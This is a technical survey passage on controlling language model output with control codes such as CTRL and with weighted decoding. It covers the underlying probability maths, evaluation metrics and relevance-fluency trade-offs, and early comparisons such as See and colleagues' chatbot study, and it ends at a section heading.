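# Control codes (CTRL) and weighted decoding as baselines for controlling language model output

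## Controlling what a language model writes, and how control is measured

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen attribute, such as a topic, a sentiment or low toxicity. Two early methods are control codes and weighted decoding. A control code is a label, such as "Science" or "Horror", that developers put in front of each document in the training data. A user who later types the same label gets text of that kind. The best-known model trained this way is CTRL, from 2019. Weighted decoding raises or lowers the probabilities of candidate words while the model writes, without changing the trained model.

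Researchers still develop control codes and weighted decoding, and also use them as baselines to compare new methods against. Some work on activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations during generation without changing its weights, has used one or both as baselines.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these steps:

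p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The last layer of the model outputs a raw score for each token, its logit u. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here t is the temperature, normally 1; a lower value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Weighted decoding relies on the fact that, at temperature 1, adding a constant c to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by eᶜ.

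Generating text requires a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts, extends each, and returns the most probable complete text it finds. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

The decoding rule strongly affects the text even without any attempt at control. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in a repetition loop, compared with 28.94% under beam search and 0.28% of human-written text. Sampling from the full distribution nearly eliminated the loops but produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together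 have enough probability to be chosen often. A control method still uses one of these decoding rules, so its output has the same faults.

### From p(x) to p(x|a)

A user who wants text about science wants a sample from p(x|a), the distribution of texts x given the attribute a. An ordinary language model supplies only p(x). Bayes' rule connects the two. The joint probability of a text and an attribute has two expansions,

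p(x, a) = p(x|a) · p(a) = p(a|x) · p(x)

and dividing by p(a), which is the same for every text, leaves

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The second factor is the probability that a given text has the attribute, such as being about science, which a classifier can estimate. Anything used to estimate this probability is an attribute model, whether a trained classifier, a second language model or a list of words. The same rule holds for each token. The probability of the next token given the attribute is proportional to the model's ordinary probability for that token, times the probability that a text beginning with the words so far and that token will have the attribute. In practice, an attribute model has to estimate the latter probability from a few words, so the result is an approximation.

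Suppose that after "The potato" a model gives "salad" a probability of 0.06 and "genome" 0.002, and that a classifier puts the chance of a science text at 0.05 after "salad" and 0.9 after "genome". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.003 for "salad" and 0.0018 for "genome". "Salad" still leads, but by a factor of less than 2 instead of 30. The classifier's probability can also be raised to a power λ, the control strength, and a larger λ gives the classifier more influence. With λ = 2, the products become 0.00015 and 0.00162, so "genome" leads by more than ten to one. Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 follows Bayes' rule. Above 1, the output no longer follows p(x|a) because it overweights the attribute.

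### Three places to act on one prompt

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with "The potato" as the prompt and science as the target topic. Without control, a medium-sized GPT-2 wrote that potatoes and cauliflower are both in season and suggested trying garlic mash.

One way to control a model's output is to label its training data. If every science document carries a label during training, the model learns p(x|a) directly and needs no attribute model at generation. This is called conditional training, and control codes are one form of it. To get science text from CTRL, Dathathri and colleagues typed "Science Text:" before the prompt. The drawback is that someone must choose the labels in advance and train a model on them.

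Control can also be applied to the output probabilities. The model computes its usual distribution for the next word after "The potato", and the attribute model then reweights it. If the attribute model is a list of scientific words, it raises the probability of each listed word by some factor, but does not directly raise the probability of equally scientific words missing from the list.

Other methods intervene earlier in the computation by changing the activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes on. This alters everything computed from them. The Plug and Play method nudges stored activations to make words from a science list more probable. GPT-2 then continued "The potato" with text that mentioned the potato's reputation as a nutritious food, recent reports of health problems, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The list included "research" but not "health".

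The last two methods both combine an attribute model with an unchanged p(x), so the Bayes factorisation applies to them as well as to weighted decoding. It describes a target distribution, which each method approaches differently. With models that follow instructions, a simpler option is to ask for the topic in the prompt. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes prompting as a method that acts during generation, alongside decoding and activation methods.

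### Measuring attribute relevance and fluency

Attribute relevance is how strongly a text shows the requested attribute, and fluency is how well-formed and natural the text is. A text can score high on one and low on the other. Liang and colleagues give the example "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

Human ratings are the usual reference for both. Dathathri and colleagues had three annotators rate each text's fluency from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores. Such ratings are noisy. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two authors each marked whether they accepted an automatic judge's fluency scores on 100 texts, and they agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

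Many studies measure relevance with a pairwise choice. An annotator sees two texts in random order, without knowing where each came from, and says which one shows the attribute more, or answers "both" or "neither". This is easier than scoring a single text, but the resulting percentage depends on which method is used for comparison, so percentages from different comparisons are not on the same scale. In the Plug and Play study, the full method scored 73.7% on sentiment when annotators compared it with its own reduced versions, and 61.1% when they compared it with weighted decoding.

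External classifiers make large tests practical. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, scored 25 continuations for each prompt in a standard toxicity test, far more text than annotators could read. But a method can score well with a classifier even when human readers disagree. Dathathri and colleagues tested a GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write positive text. A sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of its output positive, while human annotators rated 13.3% positive in the main results and 26.7% in the appendix. Such a mismatch is more likely when the same classifier both guides a method and grades it. Deng and Raffel point out that two of the trained systems in their sentiment comparison had this advantage.

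Classifiers can also change. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, receives regular updates, so Deng and Raffel rescored most of the older methods' outputs before comparing those outputs with their own method's. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) adds a check with an open-weight classifier, which gave the same relative results.

Perplexity is the common automatic stand-in for fluency. A language model, ideally a different one from the writer, computes how probable each token of the text was, and

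perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 12 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity indicates better text over only part of the range, although researchers usually read lower as better. The looping greedy text in the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues had a perplexity of 1.50, while human text had 12.38. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) repeated the last ten tokens of each of 2,786 Wikipedia passages twelve times. Mean perplexity fell from 411.99 to 4.84. The original passages' perplexities varied widely, and very high values for some short passages exaggerate the drop, but the repetition did not raise perplexity in any passage. In a related test, deleting just the final punctuation mark raised the mean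 from 169.3 to 279.5.

Bad text can still have a human-like perplexity. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes a way to build such text by picking the first 15% of tokens at random, then choosing the rest so that the running perplexity is as close as possible to that of human writing.

Distinct-n helps detect the repetitive loops that get good perplexity scores. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. Gibberish also scores well because it rarely repeats itself. The positivity-tuned GPT-2 had the highest Distinct scores in its comparison but also a perplexity of 217. Distinct-n also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that CTRL's scores were higher because they had fewer samples from it. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*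 (2026) divides the square of Distinct-2 by the logarithm of perplexity, so that repetition and incoherence both lower the score.

Recent studies mostly score outputs with a model judge, a language model given written instructions that define the score. For example, one judge prompt in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) asks for a concept rating from 0 to 2 "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". This isolates relevance, but it lets broken text earn full marks. Judges are also better at some questions than others. In *Steering Without Breaking*, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 99% of sentiment labels and 97% of topic labels, but on only 73% of fluency scores. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that steering studies often rely on a single judge, and that this judge sometimes comes from the same model family that supplied the training or test data and may then favour that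 family's habits.

### The trade-off curve

Relevance and fluency should be measured together, because a method can score well on either one without controlling the text usefully. Setting the control strength to zero preserves all of the original model's fluency, and printing the word "science" fifty times would satisfy a crude topic detector. Running a method at several strengths and recording both measures each time shows how it performs between these extremes.

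Deng and Raffel's weighted-decoding method uses a small scoring model to give each of the 20 most likely next tokens a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for less toxic continuations. The method then adds β times that reward to the token's logit. They measure toxicity by taking the worst score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averaging these scores over all prompts.

| Control strength β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
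|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.384 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.06 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 19.97 |

The two columns form a trade-off curve when plotted against each other. Raising β from 10 to 50 lowers toxicity by 0.082 and raises perplexity by about half a point, while raising it from 200 to 300 lowers toxicity by only 0.015 and raises perplexity by four points. The curve's position also depends on the sampling rule. When the model samples from the 50 most likely tokens instead of the top 20, β = 10 gives nearly the same toxicity, 0.267, at a perplexity of 16.86.

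*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) says that the model has to sacrifice part of its original objective, predicting ordinary text, for the steering objective. But stronger steering does not always give more control. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) used a toxicity classifier to bring a model's answers closer to individual users' preferences. At a strength of 10,000, the error fell by 33.60% and perplexity was 2.622. At triple that strength, the error fell by slightly less, 30.86%, and perplexity was 11.654. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for activation steering, where the expression of a personality trait peaks at low to moderate strength and then declines, while coherence falls throughout.

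One method is better than another if its curve shows more of the attribute at every level of fluency. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much fluency the user needs, so any single-number comparison depends on an unstated choice of how much fluency to require. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at the same coherence score, searching for the strength at which each method reaches it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead reports each method's strongest effect among settings that pass a minimum quality. In an emotion test, raising that minimum from 75 to 90 on a 100-point scale reduced the measured gains of two methods by more than 90 percentage points and left those of another unchanged. The steering benchmark AxBench uses the harmonic mean of concept, fluency and answer-relevance scores, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

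### What a baseline is for

The simplest baseline is the same model without control. In Deng and Raffel's sentiment test, uncontrolled GPT-2 Large continued neutral prompts positively 50.02% of the time and negative prompts 0% of the time. A method that reached 55% would therefore be an improvement of about 5 percentage points on neutral prompts but 55 on negative ones.

Comparing a new control method with existing ones helps show whether it is worth having. Dathathri and colleagues called weighted decoding a weak baseline and CTRL a strong one, because CTRL's developers had trained a large model specifically to follow labels. If a new method matches CTRL, that suggests developers can skip that training. Beating weighted decoding shows only an improvement on a method that needs few resources. A fair comparison also requires a reasonable choice of control strength for the baseline, since a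 new method at its best setting will often beat an old one at an arbitrary setting. Liang and colleagues add that comparisons should include prompting, because models now follow instructions well enough for a plain request to be a serious competitor.

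## Weighted decoding and conditional training up to their first direct comparison (2016 to early 2019)

Conditional training and weighted decoding both predate large language models. Researchers used conditional training in translation, summarisation and review-writing systems by adding labels to the training data. An early use of weighted decoding was a poetry generator whose users could raise or lower the scores of words during generation. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) then compared the two methods in a chatbot and concluded that learned control, as in conditional training, is the safer choice.

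Nearly all of these systems were recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Most were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a variant that retains information over longer stretches of text.

### Labels in translation, reviews and summaries

German has a familiar and a polite word for "you", and an English sentence often doesn't show which one to use. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) let the user choose. They trained a translation system on 5.58 million pairs of subtitle sentences, using rules about pronouns and imperative verbs to label 0.48 million of the German sentences polite and 1.09 million informal. They added the label to the end of the English sentence as one extra token. During training they showed each label only half the time, so that the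 system would still work without one. They also gave neutral sentences a random label half the time, which taught the system to ignore the label when politeness was irrelevant.

On 2,000 English sentences containing a form of "you", the system produced 351 polite and 1,471 informal translations without a label, and 1,728 polite and 64 informal translations with the polite label. A label of this kind changes the probabilities that the model learned, but strong evidence elsewhere in the input can outweigh it. For example, the system translated "You foolish boy" with the informal form even when the user had asked for politeness.

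Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, conditioned a model on six labels. Their data were 2.77 million sentences from film reviews, labelled for length, sentiment, theme, personal voice, descriptive style and whether a professional critic had written the sentence. Some labels came from the review website and others from simple rules. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. Each label value had its own learned vector, and the network received the sentence's six vectors along with the previous word at every step.

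The correct labels lowered perplexity on unseen reviews from 24.4 to 23.3. Swapping in the wrong value for personal voice raised it to 27.5, whereas the wrong sentiment raised it only to 24.3, so the model had tied personal voice much more closely to its label. All the sentences generated with the personal label contained "I" or "my", and 85.7% of those generated with the descriptive label had enough adjectives to count as descriptive. Human readers picked out the positive sentence from a positive and negative pair 86.3% of the time, and the "professional" sentence from a professional and colloquial pair 72.1% of the time. The automatic figures are inflated because Ficler and Goldberg used the same rules to label the training data and score the output, and kept at most the 100 most probable of 1,000 sentences for each combination of labels.

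Their more useful result is that a model could produce a combination of labels missing from its training data. They removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model, and requested that combination. Every generated sentence was personal and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained with such sentences included. They also trained separate models on only the sentences that matched a request. With one or two labels, a separate model sometimes had lower perplexity than the single labelled model, but each further label shrank the separate model's training set, and the labelled model then did better. CTRL later shared data across labels in the same way, at a much larger scale.

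Labels worked less well when the request was unusual for the training data. *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes a news summariser that took markers for length, source style and the people or places to mention. Its summaries included a requested name 61% of the time when the name came from the article's opening sentences, but 34% of the time when it could come from anywhere in the article. The model had particular trouble with minor names far from the beginning, which human summaries seldom mention.

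*Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) had already compared learned control with control at decoding, but only for length. It tested four ways to control the length of generated headlines. Two worked at decoding and left the trained model unchanged. One of these gave the end-of-text token a score of minus infinity until the headline reached the desired length, and the other discarded candidates outside a permitted length range. The other two trained the model to use length information. One gave it the number of bytes left at every step, and the other gave it the desired length once, by setting the network's starting memory to a trained vector multiplied by that length.

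Kikuchi and colleagues scored the headlines with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries. At 50 bytes, the learned versions scored 20.78 and 20.87, against 20.00 and 20.08 for the decoding versions. At 75 bytes, the better learned version scored 26.73, against 26.01 for the better decoding version. At 30 bytes, the two approaches did not differ significantly. Kikuchi and colleagues said the likely reason was that the training data had too few headlines that short. Training headlines averaged 30% of the length of their source sentences, while a 30-byte limit required about 15%.

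### Weighted decoding in a poetry generator

Hafez writes poems on a topic that the user supplies. It finds rhyming words related to the topic, builds a set of permitted word sequences that fit the metre and rhyme, and then has a recurrent network choose among them by beam search. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, gave users control over style by adding a term to the score of each candidate word:

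score(word) = score(text so far) + log p(word | text so far) + Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(word)

Each feature fᵢ measures some property of the word, and its weight wᵢ is the control strength. A positive weight makes words with the property more likely to be chosen, and a negative weight makes them less likely. A feature can be as simple as 1 if the word is on a list and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model's only candidates for the next word after "She bought a new" are "car", with a probability of 0.60, "coat", with 0.30, and "telescope", with 0.10, and that only "telescope" has the feature. A weight of 2 multiplies the probability of "telescope" by e², or about 7.39, raising it to 0.739. Dividing all three numbers by their new total, 1.639, gives "telescope" 0.45, "car" 0.37 and "coat" 0.18. With a weight of 5, the multiplier is about 148, and "telescope" ends up at 0.94. "Car" remains twice as likely as "coat"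 in both cases, since neither has the feature.

These probabilities apply to random sampling. Greedy decoding switches from "car" to "telescope" once the weight passes log(0.60/0.10), about 1.79. Beam search adds up the scores of all the words in a candidate text, so each word with the feature adds the bonus again. At a weight of 5, such a word raises the total whenever the model gives it a probability above e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A string of poorly fitting words can therefore outscore a sensible sentence.

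Hafez had eight features. One gave words the user requested a weight of +5 and words the user banned a weight of −5. Users could adjust the other seven with sliders, which covered curse words, repetition, alliteration, word length, relation to the topic, sentiment and concreteness. When a user asked for a more positive and alliterative love poem, "A lonely part of you and me tonight" became "A lovely dream of you and me tonight". The metre and rhyme held at any setting, because the weights only affected the choice among words that already fitted.

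In 62 sessions, users rated a default poem and then at least five more with changed settings. In 71% of the sessions, they rated at least one of the later poems higher. That figure overstates the sliders' effect, since the best of five new poems would often beat the original even with unchanged settings. Ghazvininejad and colleagues also used the ratings to choose new default weights, fitting a curve to each weight separately and taking its peak. In a cleaner test, 29 other users compared the old and new defaults on the same topics and rhyme words and preferred the new ones 59% of the time, a modest gain. According to USC Viterbi's *A Rose is a Rose is an Algorithm*, an article from the developers' university, Hafez wrote more than 10,000 poems in its first nine months.

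Dialogue researchers used the same kind of addition to avoid dull replies such as "I don't know". Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, rewarded replies that resembled the user's message in topic and meaning. These are properties of a whole reply, but beam search has to score unfinished ones, so they approximated each property with an average over words, weighted towards content words. When asked who was in charge of a spaceship, their system introduced itself as Captain Kirk, while a competing system replied that it did not know. Human judges found the system's replies richer in content than those of two competing systems and about as plausible. Baheti and colleagues set the weights on the two rewards by reading the output for 12 development sentences.

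### Trained discriminators in place of word lists

A word list cannot detect that a sentence contradicts the previous one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, kept the additive score but replaced word features with discriminators, networks trained to tell good continuations from bad ones:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + Σₖ λₖ · sₖ(x, y)

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation, and sₖ is the score from discriminator k. A discriminator takes the text written so far as input, so its score need not break down into separate scores for each word.

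The system used four discriminators. Two were trained to distinguish human continuations from the language model's own, the repetition discriminator by how closely each word resembled recent words and the style discriminator by word choice. A relevance discriminator was trained to tell the true continuation of a passage from a random one, and an entailment classifier gave higher scores to sentences that neither contradicted earlier ones nor followed logically from them. The system also learned the weights λₖ, adjusting them to bring the score of its own continuation close to that of the human one. At each step it tried ten possible next words for each of ten partial texts, scored all 100 results and sampled ten to keep.

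Readers compared pairs of five-sentence continuations. They preferred the full system to the same language model without discriminators by 47% to 32% on novels and by 47% to 34% on hotel reviews. Holtzman and colleagues then tested each discriminator alone on the reviews. The repetition discriminator won by 50% to 27%, but none of the others improved overall quality: entailment lost by 39% to 41%, relevance lost by 36% to 42%, and style tied at 38%. Most of the benefit came from stopping the model from repeating itself, and the experiment gives little reason to think that trained discriminators were good at imposing a chosen topic.

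On novels, paid raters preferred the system's continuations to the original human text, by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that the raters read too quickly to appreciate the more surprising human continuations.

### Four attributes in one chatbot

See and colleagues needed a way to vary a chatbot's properties to learn which ones make it pleasant to talk to. Others had already compared particular systems, such as Kikuchi and colleagues, who compared ways to control output length. See and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic comparison of two general-purpose control methods across several attributes.

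Their chatbot was a two-layer LSTM. They trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each person plays a character with a few given traits, such as being left-handed. It generated replies using beam search with 20 candidates. For conditional training, they automatically labelled every reply in the PersonaChat training set, learned a vector of ten numbers for each label value, and fed that vector to the network at every step while they continued training. For weighted decoding, they used the Hafez formula and left the trained model unchanged.

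| Attribute | Feature of a word in weighted decoding | Label of a reply in conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Whether it repeats an earlier content word or word pair | Overlap with the chatbot's earlier messages, in ranges |
| Specificity | How rare the word is | Average rarity of the reply's words, in ten ranges |
| Relatedness | Similarity to the partner's last message | Similarity of the whole reply to that message, in ranges |
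| Question-asking | Whether it is a question word or a question mark | Intended share of replies with a question mark, from 0% to 100% |

Five features measured whether the chatbot repeated itself within a message, repeated its earlier messages, or repeated its partner's words. Weighted decoding worked well with negative weights on these features. Conditional training failed because the human conversations contained too few repetitive replies for the model to learn what the label meant.

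**Specificity.** See and colleagues measured a word's rarity by the logarithm of the number of replies in the dataset divided by the number containing that word, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In reply to someone studying law, the uncontrolled chatbot wrote "That sounds like a lot of fun!" Under weighted decoding, with a weight of 7 on rarity, it wrote that it had majored in "practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a string of words from several languages. At −5 the whole reply was "Oh". The conditionally trained model's replies to the same message varied far less, from "Sounds like you are a great person!" at the lowest label to "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at a high one. The average rarity of its words ranged from 16.8% to 24.4% of the scale, compared with 0.6% to 71.9% under weighted decoding.

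To control how related a reply was to the user's message, See and colleagues used a weighted decoding feature close to the one that Baheti and colleagues had used for meaning. When asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot replied "I do, usually at starbucks." with a weight of 5, and listed drinks with a weight of 11. With conditional training, the model learned only a very weak connection between the label and the reply. See and colleagues concluded that their model could learn simple properties of its output, but not a relationship between output and input.

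Conditional training worked best for question-asking. See and colleagues used labels from 0 to 10 and trained label 3, for example, on a set of replies of which 30% contained a question mark. The user then set a rate for the whole conversation, and the model determined which replies contained questions. Moving the label from 0 to 10 raised the share of replies with a question from 1.40% to 97.72%. Weighted decoding used a list of question words. A negative weight on these words penalised harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a positive weight encouraged outputs like "Who? When? How?"

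The two methods also interfered with each other. When See and colleagues added repetition control, the highest question label produced questions in only 79.67% of replies, because the penalty on repeated word pairs also applied to "do you" and "what is". Using the penalty only to rank finished candidates raised the rate to 99.54%.

### What people thought of the conversations

See and colleagues tested 28 configurations of the chatbot, including two without control. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each one for six turns, then rated it on eight qualities, including fluency, making sense, interestingness and engagingness (how much they had enjoyed the conversation). Most scales ran from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the scores statistically to account for some raters being harsher than others.

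Reducing repetition made the largest difference. With beam search and no control, 46.85% of the word pairs in the chatbot's messages had already appeared in its earlier messages, against 4.65% in human conversations. Weighted decoding cut this to 0.73%, and engagingness rose from 2.29 to 2.82. Adding question control by conditional training raised the engagingness score to 2.99, while adding specificity control by weighted decoding raised it to 2.96. Human partners scored 3.04. The best chatbot matched the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which had about twelve times as much training data and no attribute control. Raters still found the best chatbot much less human than a person.

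Increasing an attribute helped only up to a point. The most engaging chatbot asked a question in 65.7% of replies, more than twice the human rate of 28.8%. Relatedness control did not help at any setting. See and colleagues had read 100 examples and judged replies more responsive at a weight of 5, but crowdworkers rated that chatbot slightly worse at listening than the same chatbot without relatedness control. They also gave it a lower score for making sense, 3.41 compared with 3.70.

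Specificity is the attribute on which raters judged both methods. The main interestingness ratings barely changed, so See and colleagues ran a more direct test. They showed crowdworkers two finished conversations, one from a specificity-controlled chatbot and one from a chatbot with repetition control alone, and asked which speaker was more interesting. Crowdworkers chose the weighted decoding chatbot in 84.1% of comparisons at a weight of 6 and 75.5% at a weight of 4. They chose the conditional training chatbot, at label 7, in 56.2%. All three were compared with the same baseline, so the percentages are directly comparable. With roughly 300 judgements per comparison, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 75.5% and 56.2%.

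A difference in word rarity does not explain that gap, because the chatbots at weight 4 and label 7 used words of almost equal average rarity (0.212 and 0.216). However, the weighted decoding chatbot asked questions in 45.5% of its replies, close to the opponent's 50.0%, while the conditionally trained one asked them in 16.5%. Questions in PersonaChat probably tend to use common words, so a model that learns to imitate replies with rare words would also learn to ask fewer questions. In the main evaluation, using conditional training to raise the question rate from 2% to 66% increased interestingness from 2.76 to 2.92.

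The chatbots also differed in how much they revealed about their characters. Raters could identify the assigned character 93% of the time at weight 4 and 82% of the time at label 7, and one of the main reasons they gave for preferring weight 4 was that the speaker described their life in more detail. See and colleagues did not test either explanation. Both illustrate how conditioning on a label also brings in whatever else is typical of the examples with that label, while weighting a word feature has other unplanned effects on the text.

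### Is learned control safer?

See and colleagues summed up the two methods by their practical demands:

- Conditional training requires retraining for a new attribute. Weighted decoding does not, but it slows down generation.
- Conditional training needs examples of the attribute. Weighted decoding can use any feature that a program can compute.
- Conditional training can control a property of a whole sentence, but its labels must be discrete. Weighted decoding can use continuous values, but only for individual words.
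- Conditional training sometimes fails to learn what a label means. Weighted decoding can force the feature to appear if the weight is high enough, at the risk of nonsense.

Earlier work had loosened some of these limits. Kikuchi and colleagues trained one of their headline models to take the desired length as a number, so learned control does not have to be discrete. Holtzman and colleagues used discriminators that scored whole passages during decoding. The need for examples has better support, since sparse data affected the shortest headlines, the minor names in news summaries and the repetition labels.

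From the last of these trade-offs See and colleagues concluded that it is safer to learn to produce text that both has the attribute and suits the context than to alter decoding afterwards. Their examples of weighted decoding at high weights bear this out. But those examples set extreme weights against labels that could never ask for anything so extreme. Their human ratings allow a fairer test, in which the two methods produce words of similar rarity:

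| Specificity setting | Word rarity | Fluency | Making sense | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, −4 | 0.150 | 3.37 | 3.52 | 2.76 |
| Conditional training, 0 | 0.148 | 3.44 | 3.61 | 2.93 |
| Weighted decoding, 4 | 0.212 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Conditional training, 7 | 0.216 | 3.43 | 3.55 | 2.91 |
| Weighted decoding, 6 | 0.255 | 3.34 | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| Conditional training, 9 | 0.246 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 2.78 |
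| Weighted decoding, 8 | 0.404 | 2.54 | 2.87 | 2.39 |

Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.1. When words are as rare as in ordinary human conversation (0.212), the two methods are practically tied on fluency and making sense. When words are more common or rarer, conditional training scores slightly higher on both, by no more than 0.1. Conditional training scores higher on engagingness when words are common, and weighted decoding does when they are rare. The large drop comes at a weighted decoding weight of 8, which produces much rarer words than any conditional training label did.

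So the ratings support only a narrower claim. Conditional training was safer mainly because its strongest setting went no higher than the top tenth of human replies, whereas a weight has no upper limit. A developer can limit the weight too, but See and colleagues noticed that the point where nonsense begins varies between messages, so a single limit will be too loose for some and too strict for others. Conditional training could also fail, by producing a fluent reply that didn't match the label. In a casual chatbot that is better than nonsense, but it would be worse if the attribute were essential.

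The comparison does not settle the general claim. See and colleagues had already ruled out conditional training for controlling relatedness and weighted decoding for controlling question-asking, so raters never saw either. Every conditionally trained chatbot the raters scored also used weighted decoding to suppress repetition, so the study has no human ratings of conditional training alone.

### How far the results reach

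Some of these findings follow from the methods and would hold for any language model. A large enough weight will override any finite difference in log-probability. A model also cannot learn a label if almost none of its training examples show the attribute.

Other findings may be specific to the small LSTM that was tested. It was pretrained on about 79 million words, compared with roughly 985 million for the competition winner. A bonus for rare words promotes more bad candidates when the model's own probabilities are poor, so a stronger chatbot might break down at a very different weight. The model may also have failed to learn relatedness because its label vector was short and its network small, and a larger model might be able to learn this relation between two messages. The heavy repetition came partly from beam search, so later systems that sample their words would start from a different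 baseline.

Studies of larger dialogue models have had mixed results. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020) compares conditional generation with the Plug and Play method, which changes activations. Its best-performing model resembles earlier systems that put a style token in the context, though the paper describes the models behind those systems as much smaller and considerably less fluent. *Taming the Beast* (2021), however, reports that the Plug and Play method could control the style and topic of a large pretrained dialogue model without a loss of fluency. This is evidence against a general rule that control has to be learned in training to be safe, but it bears only indirectly on weighted decoding.

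## CTRL: a language model trained on control codes (2019)

In September 2019, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which applied conditional training on a much larger scale than the earlier translation, review and chatbot systems. CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and was trained on 140 GB of text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it the largest language model publicly released to date.

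Most of CTRL's control codes name the source of the training text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Using sources as labels provided more than 50 codes with almost no effort, because nobody had to label texts by hand or write rules to detect an attribute. But it also meant that each code stood for everything typical of its source.

### Training with the code in first place

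CTRL learns p(x|c), the probability of a text x given a control code c:

p(x|c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

L = − Σₖ Σᵢ log p(xᵢᵏ | x₁ᵏ, …, xᵢ₋₁ᵏ, cᵏ)

where k numbers the training sequences and i numbers the tokens in each one. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. The formula differs from the ordinary one only in the added cᵏ. Since the code often helps to predict the next token, the model reduces its loss by learning what usually follows each code.

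Keskar and colleagues treated their data as a long stream of tokens and cut it into sequences of 256 or 512, each from a single source. They then added the source's code as the first token of every sequence, so even a sequence from the middle of a novel began with "Books". Other codes, such as a review's star rating or a page's web address, stayed where they occurred in the stream, often at the start of a document. A sequence from halfway through a long web page would have the code "Links" but not the address, so source codes appeared more consistently in the training sequences than other codes did.

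| Code | Training text | Further codes |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | None |
| Books | Project Gutenberg | None |
| Reviews | Amazon product reviews | "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Links | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | All or part of a web address |
| Horror | The Reddit forum r/nosleep | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Legal | The Reddit forum r/legaladvice | "Title:" or "Text:" |
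| Diet | The Reddit forum r/keto | "Title:" or "Text:" |

CTRL is a transformer, a type of network that can directly use every earlier token in its window to predict the next one. The code c is one of those tokens, with its own learned vector, so it can affect every prediction, including the first word. Without a prompt, an ordinary model samples its first word from the general distribution p(x₁), whereas CTRL samples it from p(x₁|c). When Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL only "Running" and "Text:", it wrote a post by someone returning to running who hoped to cover at least three miles a day.

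A control code works like a prompt whose meaning the developers fixed during training, so the user doesn't have to work out which opening words would suggest a horror story. But CTRL has no setting for control strength. A user can choose among five review ratings but cannot ask for "Horror" at half or double strength, so CTRL has no trade-off curve like that of weighted decoding.

### The same prompt under different codes

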